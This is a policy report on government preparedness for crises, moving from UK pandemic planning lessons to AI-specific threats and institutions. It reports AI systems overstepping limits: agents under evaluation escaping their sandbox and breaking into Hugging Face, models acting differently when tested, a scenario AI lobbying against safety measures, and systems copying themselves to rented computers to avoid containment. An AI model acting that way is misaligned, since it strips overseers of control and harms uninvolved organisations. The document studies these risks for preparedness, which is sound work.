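The planners' choice of virus is unlikely to be the main reason for the failure. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that the planners failed to anticipate spread by people without symptoms. But Hallett's own summary of past pandemics lists widespread infection without symptoms for both influenza and COVID-19, and not for SARS. In this respect, the influenza that Britain had planned for was more like COVID-19 than the SARS that Taiwan had learned from.

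Matt Hancock, who was health secretary when the pandemic began, told the inquiry that planning only to deal with a pandemic's consequences was a much bigger error than planning for influenza. Hancock had an interest in blaming a strategy written under his predecessors, which he had left unchanged since taking office in 2018, but his argument fits the evidence. Testing, tracing and quarantine slowed COVID-19 in Asia even though the disease differed from SARS. A plan with no means of slowing transmission would also have allowed a great many deaths from severe influenza.

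British officials had known about the alternative for years. The country had only one confirmed case of SARS, but a government exercise in June 2003 identified the need for contact tracing and quarantine. In 2005 the Health Protection Agency reported that these measures had controlled SARS abroad without a vaccine or a rapid test. In a 2016 exercise called Alice, officials rehearsed a MERS outbreak that grew from three patients to 50 cases with 650 contacts. They agreed on 12 actions, including a paper on how South Korea had managed its MERS outbreak and a study of the costs and benefits of quarantine. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and neither the paper nor the quarantine planning was completed.

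Even the United Kingdom's preparations for influenza were unfinished. In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of an influenza pandemic. The organisers concluded that the country could not cope with a severe one. By June 2020, the government had not finished acting on 14 of the exercise's 22 lessons. The United Kingdom is therefore an imperfect test of specific preparation, because its experience partly reflects a failure to carry that preparation out.

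The delays happened partly because officials had moved to Operation Yellowhammer, the planning for leaving the European Union without a deal. Two former ministers told the inquiry that this work had helped with COVID-19, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff, stockpiled medicines and learned more about its supply chains. They were defending their own decisions, but the claim is plausible, since spare staff and medical supplies are useful in many emergencies besides the one they were acquired for.

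Hallett's ten recommendations include planning for a wide range of scenarios instead of a single worst case, using outside experts to challenge official thinking, and creating an independent body to advise on emergencies. She also recommended that governments hold a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, publish the findings within three months and say within six months what they will do about them. These exercise and reporting requirements would address the failure after Alice and Cygnus most directly, because outsiders could see which lessons nobody had acted on.

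The health department had already begun to change its approach. In its *Pandemic Preparedness Strategic Capability Review* (2021), it proposed developing abilities that it could use against many health threats. The UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* (2026) replaced the 2011 document and is organised around five ways a disease can spread: through the air, by mouth, through blood or sex, by touch, and through carriers such as mosquitoes. This approach is broader than planning for one virus but more specific than planning for emergencies in general. For example, planners can prepare masks and ventilation for any airborne disease without knowing which one will come.

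The government tested its readiness in autumn 2025 with Exercise Pegasus, which the UK Government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* describes as the largest pandemic exercise in the country's history. The government has also promised large-scale testing and tracing services and a draft law covering a range of diseases. The improvements in England are mostly plans so far, due by 2030, and the country also had plans in 2019.

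### Vaccines built for other viruses

The United Kingdom did much better with vaccines. Hallett's *Module 4 Chair's Statement* says new vaccines can take 10 to 20 years to develop and approve. Yet the country began using COVID-19 vaccines within a year of its first identified case. According to Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry's Module 4 report*, the inquiry attributed this speed to decades of earlier research on vaccine platforms.

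A vaccine platform is a method of making vaccines against different diseases with mostly the same parts. The Oxford vaccine used a harmless adenovirus, a relative of some common cold viruses, to carry a gene into human cells. The cells follow the gene's instructions to make a protein found on the surface of the dangerous virus, and the immune system learns to recognise it. To make a vaccine against a different disease, scientists replace the gene and keep the carrier, and they can reuse much of what they know about manufacturing, doses and side effects. Vaccines based on messenger RNA, which carries the instructions directly, have the same advantage.

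Scientists at Oxford had been using their platform to develop a vaccine against MERS. A witness statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) says that by late January 2020 Sarah Gilbert, one of the lead scientists, was working on a version for the new coronavirus. The clinical trial was ready about three months after the team received the virus's genetic sequence, according to the NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre.

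MERS never caused a pandemic, so in 2019 the research on it might have seemed a poor investment if judged by its original purpose. It proved valuable because scientists could reuse parts of it. This was partly luck, since the virus behind COVID-19 was also a coronavirus and its surface protein was a good target. A vaccine platform saves time only when scientists know what to put into it. Decades of research have not produced a vaccine against HIV, which changes quickly and hides inside immune cells.

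### When specific preparation pays

Specific preparation is most valuable against a threat that keeps returning. Haque, Hashizume and colleagues list cyclones in Bangladesh in 24 of the 50 years from 1960 to 2009, so the country had many chances to use what it had built and find its faults. Preparing for a rarer threat helps only if the next crisis is similar enough to the expected one for the same response to work. Whether the two have similar causes matters less, as the contrast between influenza and SARS shows. Planners could check this by listing what they would do in each of several scenarios and seeing which actions recur.

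Recent experience helps, mainly because it persuades politicians to fund preparations. British officials had written down many of the lessons that Taiwan and South Korea learned, but SARS and MERS had harmed few people in Britain, and other work took priority. Experience can also mislead. Hallett concludes that the mild swine flu pandemic of 2009 gave British governments a false sense of security. Older experience can still help if someone maintains what it produced, as in Taiwan, which was still ready 17 years after SARS.

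Exercises can partly replace experience, but only if officials then fix the problems they reveal. British governments held repeated exercises between 2003 and 2018, many of which exposed the same gaps in testing, isolation and hospital capacity. None rehearsed mass testing or a lockdown. Real warnings also provide practice, but some Bangladeshis stay at home during cyclones because earlier warnings proved false.

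Preparations that can be reused against other threats matter most when planners are unsure what is coming. A plan that works against only one threat is of little use unless that threat is likely to be the one that arrives. Laboratories, trained volunteers and vaccine platforms keep some of their value when the forecast is wrong. Governments can plan for reuse from the start, for example by paying laboratories to practise switching to a new test at short notice.

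General capacity still limits what a country can prepare. Bangladesh succeeded at a task that volunteers could carry out with megaphones and nearby shelters. South Korea's testing network needed advanced laboratories, capable regulators and companies that could produce tests within weeks. A poorer state could not have assembled these simply by deciding to prepare for MERS. The United Kingdom could have built such a network before 2020, but its officials did not.

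## How much of an AI crisis could existing government machinery handle?

Responding to an AI crisis would partly involve work that governments already do. If someone used an AI system to help make a dangerous virus, health officials would still have to find the sick and trace their contacts. Mengesha and colleagues concentrate on four kinds of crisis that researchers find especially worrying: AI-aided biological attacks, AI-aided cyberattacks, loss of control and seizures of power. In a loss of control, AI systems act outside anyone's control, and regaining it is hard or impossible. In a seizure of power, a person or group uses AI to take over a government or to escape the limits on their authority. In all four, a government has to detect the problem, decide what to do, contain the harm and recover. Existing agencies could do most of this in a biological attack but much less of it in a loss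 of control.

### Biological attacks and cyberattacks

Health agencies already know most of the steps in responding to a biological attack. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, lists early detection networks, contact tracing, quarantine, and stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics. The decisions would also fall to people with relevant experience, such as health ministers and their scientific advisers.

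No health agency is responsible for the AI system itself. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) considers a threat in which users get round the safeguards of a publicly released model to develop biological weapons. Officials could contain one outbreak while others used the same model to prepare another. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can fix the safeguards. But if it has published the weights, the numbers that make the model work, nobody can recall the copies. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a more robust defence because it doesn't depend on which model the attacker used.

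There is also an established routine for responding to cyberattacks. National cyber agencies collect reports and issue warnings, while the organisations under attack disconnect the infected parts of their networks and rebuild from offline backups. These steps can work whether a person or an AI wrote the malicious code. However, British hospitals struggled with WannaCry, which involved no AI. AI could let attackers hit many more targets at once, possibly far more than a national response team could help.

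### Loss of control

A loss of control over AI might at first look like a cyberattack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND, an American research organisation, ran four times. Across the runs, 50 officials, former officials and analysts played the president's senior security advisers. They first faced a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and power and water systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents acting on their own were responsible and were spreading through networks worldwide.

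The players' preferred response depended on who had attacked. If the attacker was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If the attacker was an out-of-control AI system, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They could hardly do both, but they identified steps that made sense in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be infected.

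In an AI crisis, governments would depend on companies for much of the evidence. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) reports that detection relies on tests and monitoring by AI developers, with little independent checking. Models may also behave differently in tests than in use. In a scenario from Wasil and colleagues, some of a developer's employees are alarmed by its new system but don't know whom in the government to tell.

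Somani and colleagues also found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a scale of warning levels. Level 2 includes isolated incidents with AI systems in everyday use. At level 5, the harm is widespread and corrective measures no longer work. The scale could speed up decisions, but only if someone with the power to act hears about the incidents in time.

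Containment has the weakest precedent. Somani and colleagues consider firewalls and malware detection essential, but say containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes a system that deliberately undermines human control from an accident, such as a society becoming so dependent on AI that it cannot agree to switch it off. It recommends measures like circuit breakers for accidents, and measures that can escalate against a hostile system. RAND's players thought the American government would struggle to shut down even the robots and industrial controls that an AI system might take over. The government would need help from the companies that make and run them, some of which are abroad.

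Recovery would be more familiar, since emergency agencies already restore power, water and transport after storms. After a loss of control over an AI system, however, they would also need to establish that no copy of the system remained in the equipment they were about to restart. That would be harder than confirming that floodwater has gone, which engineers can see.

### Seizure of power

Coups have usually needed many people, any of whom might refuse to take part or warn others. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how advanced AI could remove this obstacle. In its scenario, a company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the company's next AI system and begin to use it to gain power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) raises the related concern that automating the work of police officers and soldiers would weaken a check on governments, since people in these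 jobs can refuse certain orders.

Emergency agencies can contribute little against an illegitimate seizure of power. Journalists, legislators and courts might detect it, and courts or elections might reverse it. But the officials with the authority to contain it could be the people carrying it out, or could owe their positions to those people.

State capacity could make this kind of crisis worse, because complete records, obedient officials and efficient police are useful to whoever captures the government. Ahlbom and Povitkina found that better institutions were associated with fewer disaster victims only in countries that were also fairly democratic. Disasters are a distant comparison, but the benefit of a capable state in this kind of crisis also depends on who controls it.

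### Rating what governments would need

Governments usually rank threats by likelihood and impact, which works badly when nobody can estimate the likelihood. Mengesha and colleagues instead collected a wide range of scenarios and asked what a government would need to be able to do in each.

The researchers chose three features for each kind of crisis, each with two possible values, to make the range of scenarios as wide as possible. For loss of control, the features were whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI systems have started to improve themselves. The researchers looked for scenarios to fit each of the eight combinations and preferred the more severe when several fitted. A wide range matters because the choice of scenarios affects which capabilities a planning exercise identifies. In an older American exercise, 12 of the 15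 scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards terrorist threats.

Mengesha and colleagues define a capability as an action that a government can apply to a target, such as cutting off an AI system that is in use. They put three yes-or-no questions, which they call gates, to each capability in each scenario:

- Does the scenario create a need for it?
- Could a competent government use it in time without having prepared?
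- Would the response fail without it?

They then scored its effectiveness and its harmful side effects, each from 1 to 3. Suppose an AI system has escaped from its developer and is renting computers from a cloud company. Ordering the company to cut it off might be effective and indispensable. But if no law allows such an order and no official knows whom to call, the government could not give the order in time.

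The question about acting without preparation is close to the question of how much general capacity would help in an AI crisis. The researchers estimated the gap between what the scenarios demanded and what a government could improvise at 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for power concentration, their name for seizures of power and similar crises. The gap was smaller for biological attacks (38 per cent) and cyberattacks (36 per cent) because existing institutions could handle more of the response.

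Loss of control also required more capabilities to work at once. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities the researchers rated were indispensable, so a single gap could defeat the response. If each of the 12 had a 90 per cent chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would work would be only 28 per cent. If a crisis required just three, it would be 73 per cent. Biological scenarios had few indispensable capabilities, so a government could make useful progress by fixing one weakness at a time. It might gain little against loss of control until it had fixed nearly all of its weaknesses.

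Which capabilities a government should build first depends on its goals, so Mengesha and colleagues applied several decision rules to the ratings. A capability's score under each rule is the share of scenarios in which it meets the conditions in the table.

| Rule | Conditions a capability must meet |
|---|---|
| No-regret | Needed, at least partly effective, and without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | Able to change the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
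| Do no harm | At least partly effective, at a cost only in money and effort |
| Load-bearing | At least partly effective and indispensable |
| Worst case | At least partly effective and indispensable in a scenario that threatens human existence |

Coordination, meaning mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, came first under most of the rules. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government could therefore start on it before deciding how much risk to accept. The government could name a lead institution for each kind of crisis and check how well officials know the companies and foreign regulators they would have to work with.

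This agreement between the rules is less impressive than it seems, because four of the five require only partial effectiveness, and mobilising institutions helps at least a little in almost any crisis. Under the rule that counts only decisive capabilities, its score fell to 0.04, and containing AI systems in use scored highest, at 0.32. Mobilising institutions is an inexpensive first step, but by these ratings it rarely ends a crisis by itself.

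The researchers offer these results as a demonstration of the method, not as firm findings. They rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves. Many of the ratings concern actions that no government has ever attempted. When rating a capability, they also assumed that any others it relied on were missing, which may have made improvisation look harder than it would be. The averages for the four kinds of scenario hide much of the variation, because scenarios of the same kind differed from each other about as much as the four kinds did.

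The ratings are also for a generic competent government, so they cannot show whether countries with higher government effectiveness would cope better. The exact percentages deserve little weight, but biological attacks and cyberattacks plausibly have the smaller gaps because they are the crises governments already have agencies for.

### Scoring countries on resilience to AI

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing countries on three groups of indicators. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely, coping capacity the means of responding straight after a shock, and adaptive capacity the longer-term policies that reduce the risk. The framework treats state capacity as a background condition for every risk, alongside economic development, democracy and peace. Possible measures of state capacity include tax revenue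 as a share of GDP and the impartiality of public services.

So far the framework covers only cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks. Gandhi and colleagues considered adding loss of control but thought its definitions were not developed enough to assess it this way. The framework therefore omits both kinds of crisis in which Mengesha and colleagues found existing institutions weakest.

In a trial on Australia, Gandhi and colleagues took many of the figures on biological risk from the 2021 GHS Index. Australia scored 100 per cent for its epidemiology workforce and 66.7 per cent for emergency preparedness and planning. For one item, the researchers report a B− that Claude, an AI model, gave the country's plan for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, judged against a NATO standard. They identified some specific gaps, such as having no requirement to screen synthetic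 DNA orders. But they calculated no overall score and had no baseline for judging whether Australia's results were good enough.

A high cybersecurity ranking can be misleading. Australia is in the top tier of the Global Cybersecurity Index, yet only 15 per cent of its government bodies met the required security practices in 2024.

The GHS Index's record suggests that the framework's background conditions may predict outcomes better than its specific items. In the study by Ledesma and colleagues, government effectiveness was much more closely linked to COVID-19 mortality than emergency planning or the size of the epidemiology workforce were. One improvement on the GHS Index is that the framework takes some account of exposure by treating heavy reliance on digital services as a vulnerability.

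Gandhi and colleagues suggest that developers could use the results to decide how strict a model's safeguards should be in each country. A high score would be a poor reason to loosen safeguards until someone has tested the framework against real outcomes. Even with a reliable score, loosening them would be risky, because an attacker could use a model in a resilient country to attack a fragile one.

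### Would lessons from the pandemic apply?

An AI crisis might move too fast for existing government machinery. Governments had weeks or months to learn from each other during COVID-19, and many of the benefits of good administration, such as vaccine delivery, took even longer to appear. Chatham House, a British think tank, expects pure improvisation to be too slow for an AI crisis. But some AI crises would unfold at a familiar pace. A biological attack would spread like any other epidemic, and *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a gradual loss of control in which institutions lose effective oversight without any single moment of crisis.

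Unlike a virus, an AI system might study a government's plans and look for weaknesses, as human attackers can. In the loss-of-control scenario that Wasil and colleagues describe, the system can tell when researchers are testing it, and it helps its allies in the company argue against stronger safety measures. Studies of COVID-19 and natural disasters reveal little about how governments perform against such an opponent. Counter-terrorism and war may be better guides, and governments have long experience of both.

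Another difference is that private companies hold much of the evidence and expertise. A health agency can test patients itself, but even a very competent agency would have no independent way to inspect an AI system on a company's computers. *Signals in the Noise* argues that developers and cloud companies have the most revealing evidence of a loss of control, but have no duty to share it and don't always have an incentive to. Some laws now require developers to report serious incidents, but a report is useful only if the government can act on it. Technical expertise is concentrated in a handful of companies, according to the American think tank CNAS (2025). FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear weapons and the internet, which both began inside government. General capacity could still help indirectly if a government used it before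 the crisis, because a capable state might find it easier to hire specialists and enforce reporting rules.

Most leading developers are also in a few countries. During COVID-19, nearly every government could at least decide what happened on its own territory. Mengesha and colleagues note that in an AI crisis, cutting off computing power would be easier for the country where the computers are. Australia has a capable government, but it does not develop the most advanced general-purpose models and depends heavily on foreign technology companies. Gandhi and colleagues note that Facebook blocked Australian news for eight days in 2021, which disrupted public health messages during the pandemic. If a loss of control began abroad, such a country might only be able to limit the damage at home.

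The people responding to an AI crisis may depend on AI. *AI Behind Closed Doors* warns that governments could come to rely on advanced systems for critical strategic operations. If an ambulance service used AI for dispatch, for example, shutting down a dangerous model could also slow the ambulances. Such services would need staff who could still work without AI. But Bengio and colleagues expect AI to help defenders by finding software flaws, speeding up drug development and improving emergency management.

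Existing capacity seems most likely to transfer to recovery and to keeping essential services running, because an AI crisis would harm people largely through ordinary systems such as hospitals, power grids and food supplies. Reserves and backup systems would also make containment easier. RAND's players worried that their emergency measures would do serious economic and social damage. A country whose hospitals could work for two weeks without their usual networks could tolerate a longer shutdown than one whose hospitals would fail within a day.

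These services depend on each other, and planners can learn how from past disasters. Bengio and colleagues report that after Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly, but problems on roads and railways kept staff from getting to work and flights remained delayed. An AI-aided attack on transport could cause the same problem. Public trust might also matter, as it did in the pandemic, because a government that shut down networks would be asking people to put up with disruption for reasons they could not check. Players in two of the four RAND exercises discussed how the public might react, including the danger of panic.

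Governments could also copy coordination methods from other fields. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) gives three examples: the lead agencies that the United States assigns to sectors such as energy, the deadlines for reporting outbreaks under the International Health Regulations, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's common scale for nuclear incidents. These establish in advance whom to contact, when to raise the alarm and how to rate the seriousness of an event. The rules would be easier to copy than the trust that officials in those fields built over decades of practice, often after disasters had persuaded governments to act. For AI, governments would need this coordination in place before the first major crisis.

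## What have governments prepared for AI in particular, and has it been tested?

By late 2026 several governments had made preparations specifically for AI crises. Most help prevent an incident or alert officials to one, but few establish who would stop a dangerous AI system, or how. Three events that year tested parts of these preparations. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company. In November, a series of computer outages hit large organisations, and Anthropic announced that one of its models had found a new attack on a kind of encryption.

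The table sorts the main arrangements by what they would do.

| Arrangement | Status | Main function |
|---|---|---|
| AI security institutes | Government research bodies | Prevention and detection |
| EU incident reporting | Law, with a voluntary code | Detection |
| California incident reporting | Law | Detection |
| UK National Capabilities Assessment | Internal government review | Response to emergencies in general |
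| China's National Emergency Response Plan | Government plan | Prevention and detection |
| US–China incident channel | Agreement between governments | Detection and response |
| White House accord | Voluntary commitments by companies | Prevention |

### Plans and agreements

The British government writes plans for the emergencies listed in its National Risk Register. In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include loss of control of AI. In a written answer titled *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister, Jarvis (2026), replied that the 2025 register covered AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-running problem rather than a sudden emergency. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) came out on 14 July, and BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) reports that its new entries include digital resilience failure.

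Mengesha and colleagues point out that the classified assessment behind the register also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, or less likely than once in 100,000 years. Nobody can estimate the probability of a loss of control over AI with any confidence, so officials could leave it out as either too distant or too unlikely.

Treating loss of control as a sudden emergency could lead to a central plan for it, including the threshold that Somani and colleagues found missing. In an update on its response to the COVID-19 inquiry, the UK government reports that the Cabinet Office has written such a plan for each catastrophic risk. Each plan gives thresholds at which the Cabinet Office would start to lead the response, and sets out who would then do what. *UK Resilience Academy* (Jarvis, 2026), another written answer, describes a new programme in which independent experts check preparations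 for the most significant risks.

The 2026 National Capabilities Assessment covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities. According to Mengesha and colleagues, it was the first to include red-teaming, in which reviewers deliberately look for weaknesses. These capabilities are used in many kinds of emergency, so the assessment is mainly a check on general resilience.

The AI Security Institute does much of the British government's work on AI in particular, testing advanced models and studying how to make them safer. When a member of Parliament asked how departments coordinate their preparations for loss of control, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, pointed to the institute's research. This research and testing can prevent some incidents and reveal warning signs, but other bodies would have to shut down a data centre or restore a hospital's network.

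China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics as emergencies that call for "mass monitoring and prevention", according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The paper takes this as a sign that Chinese authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes. That is a fair reading, but the listing does not show that officials know how they would respond.

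The United States has no federal plan for what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold, according to The Future Society's *AI security policy*. The Future Society campaigns for such plans, so it has an interest in stressing the gap. The main recent federal step is a voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check.

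Outside auditors could prevent some incidents by finding weak controls early. They would help little after a system had escaped, unless the companies also agreed to share what the auditors knew with the people responding.

The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could help governments facing the same problem as the players in RAND's exercises, who had to decide whether China or an out-of-control AI system had attacked Los Angeles. Its value would depend on whether each government believed the other's denials, and that trust is hard to start building during an attack.

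### Duties to report incidents

California, New York and the European Union require developers to report some AI incidents. The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice, whose signatories promise to track and document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. Bengio and colleagues list Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. They considered it too early to judge whether the Code had made anyone more resilient, and full enforcement was not due until mid-2026.

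California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and sooner if it poses an imminent risk of death, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. The reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's general emergency agency. Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

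Sending reports to an emergency agency helps because its staff already know how to mobilise help. But developers submit the reports confidentially, and CalMatters (2025) notes that the law's transparency measures do not give the public full visibility, so a hospital or software company might not learn of a danger the state already knew about. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed report could help an attacker.

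A reporting duty is also limited by how well the developer monitors its own systems. The deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors badly has nothing to report.

### What RAND proposed and what is missing

Somani and colleagues proposed measures for every stage of a loss-of-control emergency in a 2025 RAND report. To detect one, governments and developers would agree on a definition and warning signs, improve the tests for those signs, and track large computing resources. To escalate the response, developers would write procedures for raising the alarm and practise them regularly. Governments would consider making reports mandatory and would give developers' employees a protected way to disclose dangers. For containment, developers would prepare fast, adaptable measures, and governments would help protect the models from theft.

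Governments have acted on some of these proposals. Three jurisdictions require reports, and California's law protects whistleblowers. Oversight of computing power is a larger gap. The Future Society notes that no American agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them. Without this information, an agency would struggle to find a system that had copied itself to rented computers.

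The proposals rest on expert judgement, and nobody had tried them in a real emergency when Somani and colleagues wrote. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* argues that the literature on loss of control deals almost entirely with prevention and hardly at all with managing an incident. It also distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. In the impossible cases, a response plan comes too late, so governments would need to have already reduced the number of systems an AI could attack.

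In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reviewed efforts to build resilience to AI and found them "uneven and largely untested". They group the measures by whether they help society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt afterwards. Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are relatively mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage. There is little concrete evidence that most of the measures work in an AI crisis. Many of the examples come from emergencies that did not involve AI, so they may not apply to one that does.

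Funding is small too. The British institute awarded grants worth up to £4 million in total for protecting society's systems, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but to a range of causes that includes AI resilience. Bengio and colleagues say funding is short partly because, when a company pays for better defences, much of the gain goes to people who paid nothing, so each company spends less than would be best for everyone.

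### The break-in at Hugging Face

Five months after that review, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved organisation's systems on their own from start to finish. The timeline shows how long each step of the response took.

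| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | The main phase of the agents' attack begins |
| 11–13 July | The attack reaches its peak |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken in |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
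| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |
| 23 July | A White House official says the president's technology adviser has been briefed |
| 31 July | Leaders of a House subcommittee ask OpenAI for a briefing |
| 10 August | A California official says the incident did not require a report |
| 30 September | California's attorney general serves OpenAI with a subpoena |
| 16 November | The attorney general sues OpenAI |

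The dates up to 21 July come mainly from Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the peak to identify its own agents, and later admitted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an AI-assisted detection system picked up the attack, and that the company brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement. It has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes, any day of the week. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face shut down the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it with the tests.

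A Chinese open-source model also contributed to the defence, according to Sherman's *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (2026). In a letter published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), the subcommittee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat observed that safeguards against misuse can also stop defenders from using AI models to investigate an attack. A government that relies on AI tools in an emergency would need to arrange access to unrestricted versions in advance.

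Officials had little to do with stopping the attack. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED. Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) reports that Trump's tech adviser, Michael Kratsios, was monitoring the situation two days after OpenAI's announcement, by which time the danger from this attack had passed.

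California's reporting law did not apply to the escape of OpenAI's agents. The law covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and some kinds of deceptive behaviour by models, but it excludes events during a safety evaluation. The agents were undergoing one when they escaped. The Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* adds that similar escapes at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either.

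A wider definition alone would not have made the response faster. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that it was responsible, so a 15-day deadline would have given it until 4 August, two weeks after it told the public. A reporting duty would matter more for incidents that a company wants to keep quiet. State senator Scott Wiener argues that an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the break-in. That bill required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Wiener wrote both bills and was running for Congress. Nobody can know whether an annual audit would have found the weakness in time.

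The inquiry after the incident depended at first on OpenAI's cooperation. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. They learned a great deal about the agents' behaviour. But according to Mission Local, they had agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. A government would most need to answer those questions before the next incident.

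METR has since called for independent investigations with much wider access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what investigators would need, including complete records of the agents' activity, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the models themselves. Investigators could then try to reproduce the behaviour and find its cause.

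California's attorney general had legal powers that METR lacked. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state's complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which long predate modern AI. It is asking the court to order changes at OpenAI, impose penalties of $2,500 per violation and make the company give up any profits from the alleged practices.

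OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The court has not yet decided whether any of the state's claims are right.

Ordinary security work by a private company therefore stopped the attack, and the most forceful official response relied on general legal powers. The AI-specific law contributed almost nothing. This is only limited evidence in favour of general capacity, because Hugging Face is a technology company with its own AI-assisted monitoring, and a hospital or a water company might have taken much longer to notice the attack. Former officials told Nextgov/FCW that old systems, contractors and the government's own use of AI could open similar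 paths into federal networks (*Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face*, 2026).

The attack was also easier to end than many loss-of-control scenarios would be. The agents were trying to do well on a test, and they were working from OpenAI's own research systems, where the company could stop them once it knew. The case is therefore little evidence of how officials would perform against a system that had copied itself elsewhere and was trying to stay hidden. The attack became known because the victim noticed it, so the case may make detection look easier than it usually is.

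### The discovery about encryption

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. One paper describes a much faster way for a quantum computer to solve some of the mathematical problems these methods rely on. Governments and companies around the world are moving to lattice methods, so a complete break would have been very serious.

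The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, quickly found that the attack does not break the two American standards based on lattices (*Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, 2026). The panel expected the attack to improve but advised organisations to keep moving to the new methods. On 3 December the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which issues both, announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in the standards.

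NIST is a permanent specialist body that had spent years choosing these standards and testing them with outside cryptographers, so it did not have to find experts or learn the subject after the announcement. Its staff could do this work whether the discovery came from a person or an AI. Software had also checked the proofs, so the reviewers could concentrate on what the results meant for real systems. This preparation was specific to failures of encryption rather than AI crises.

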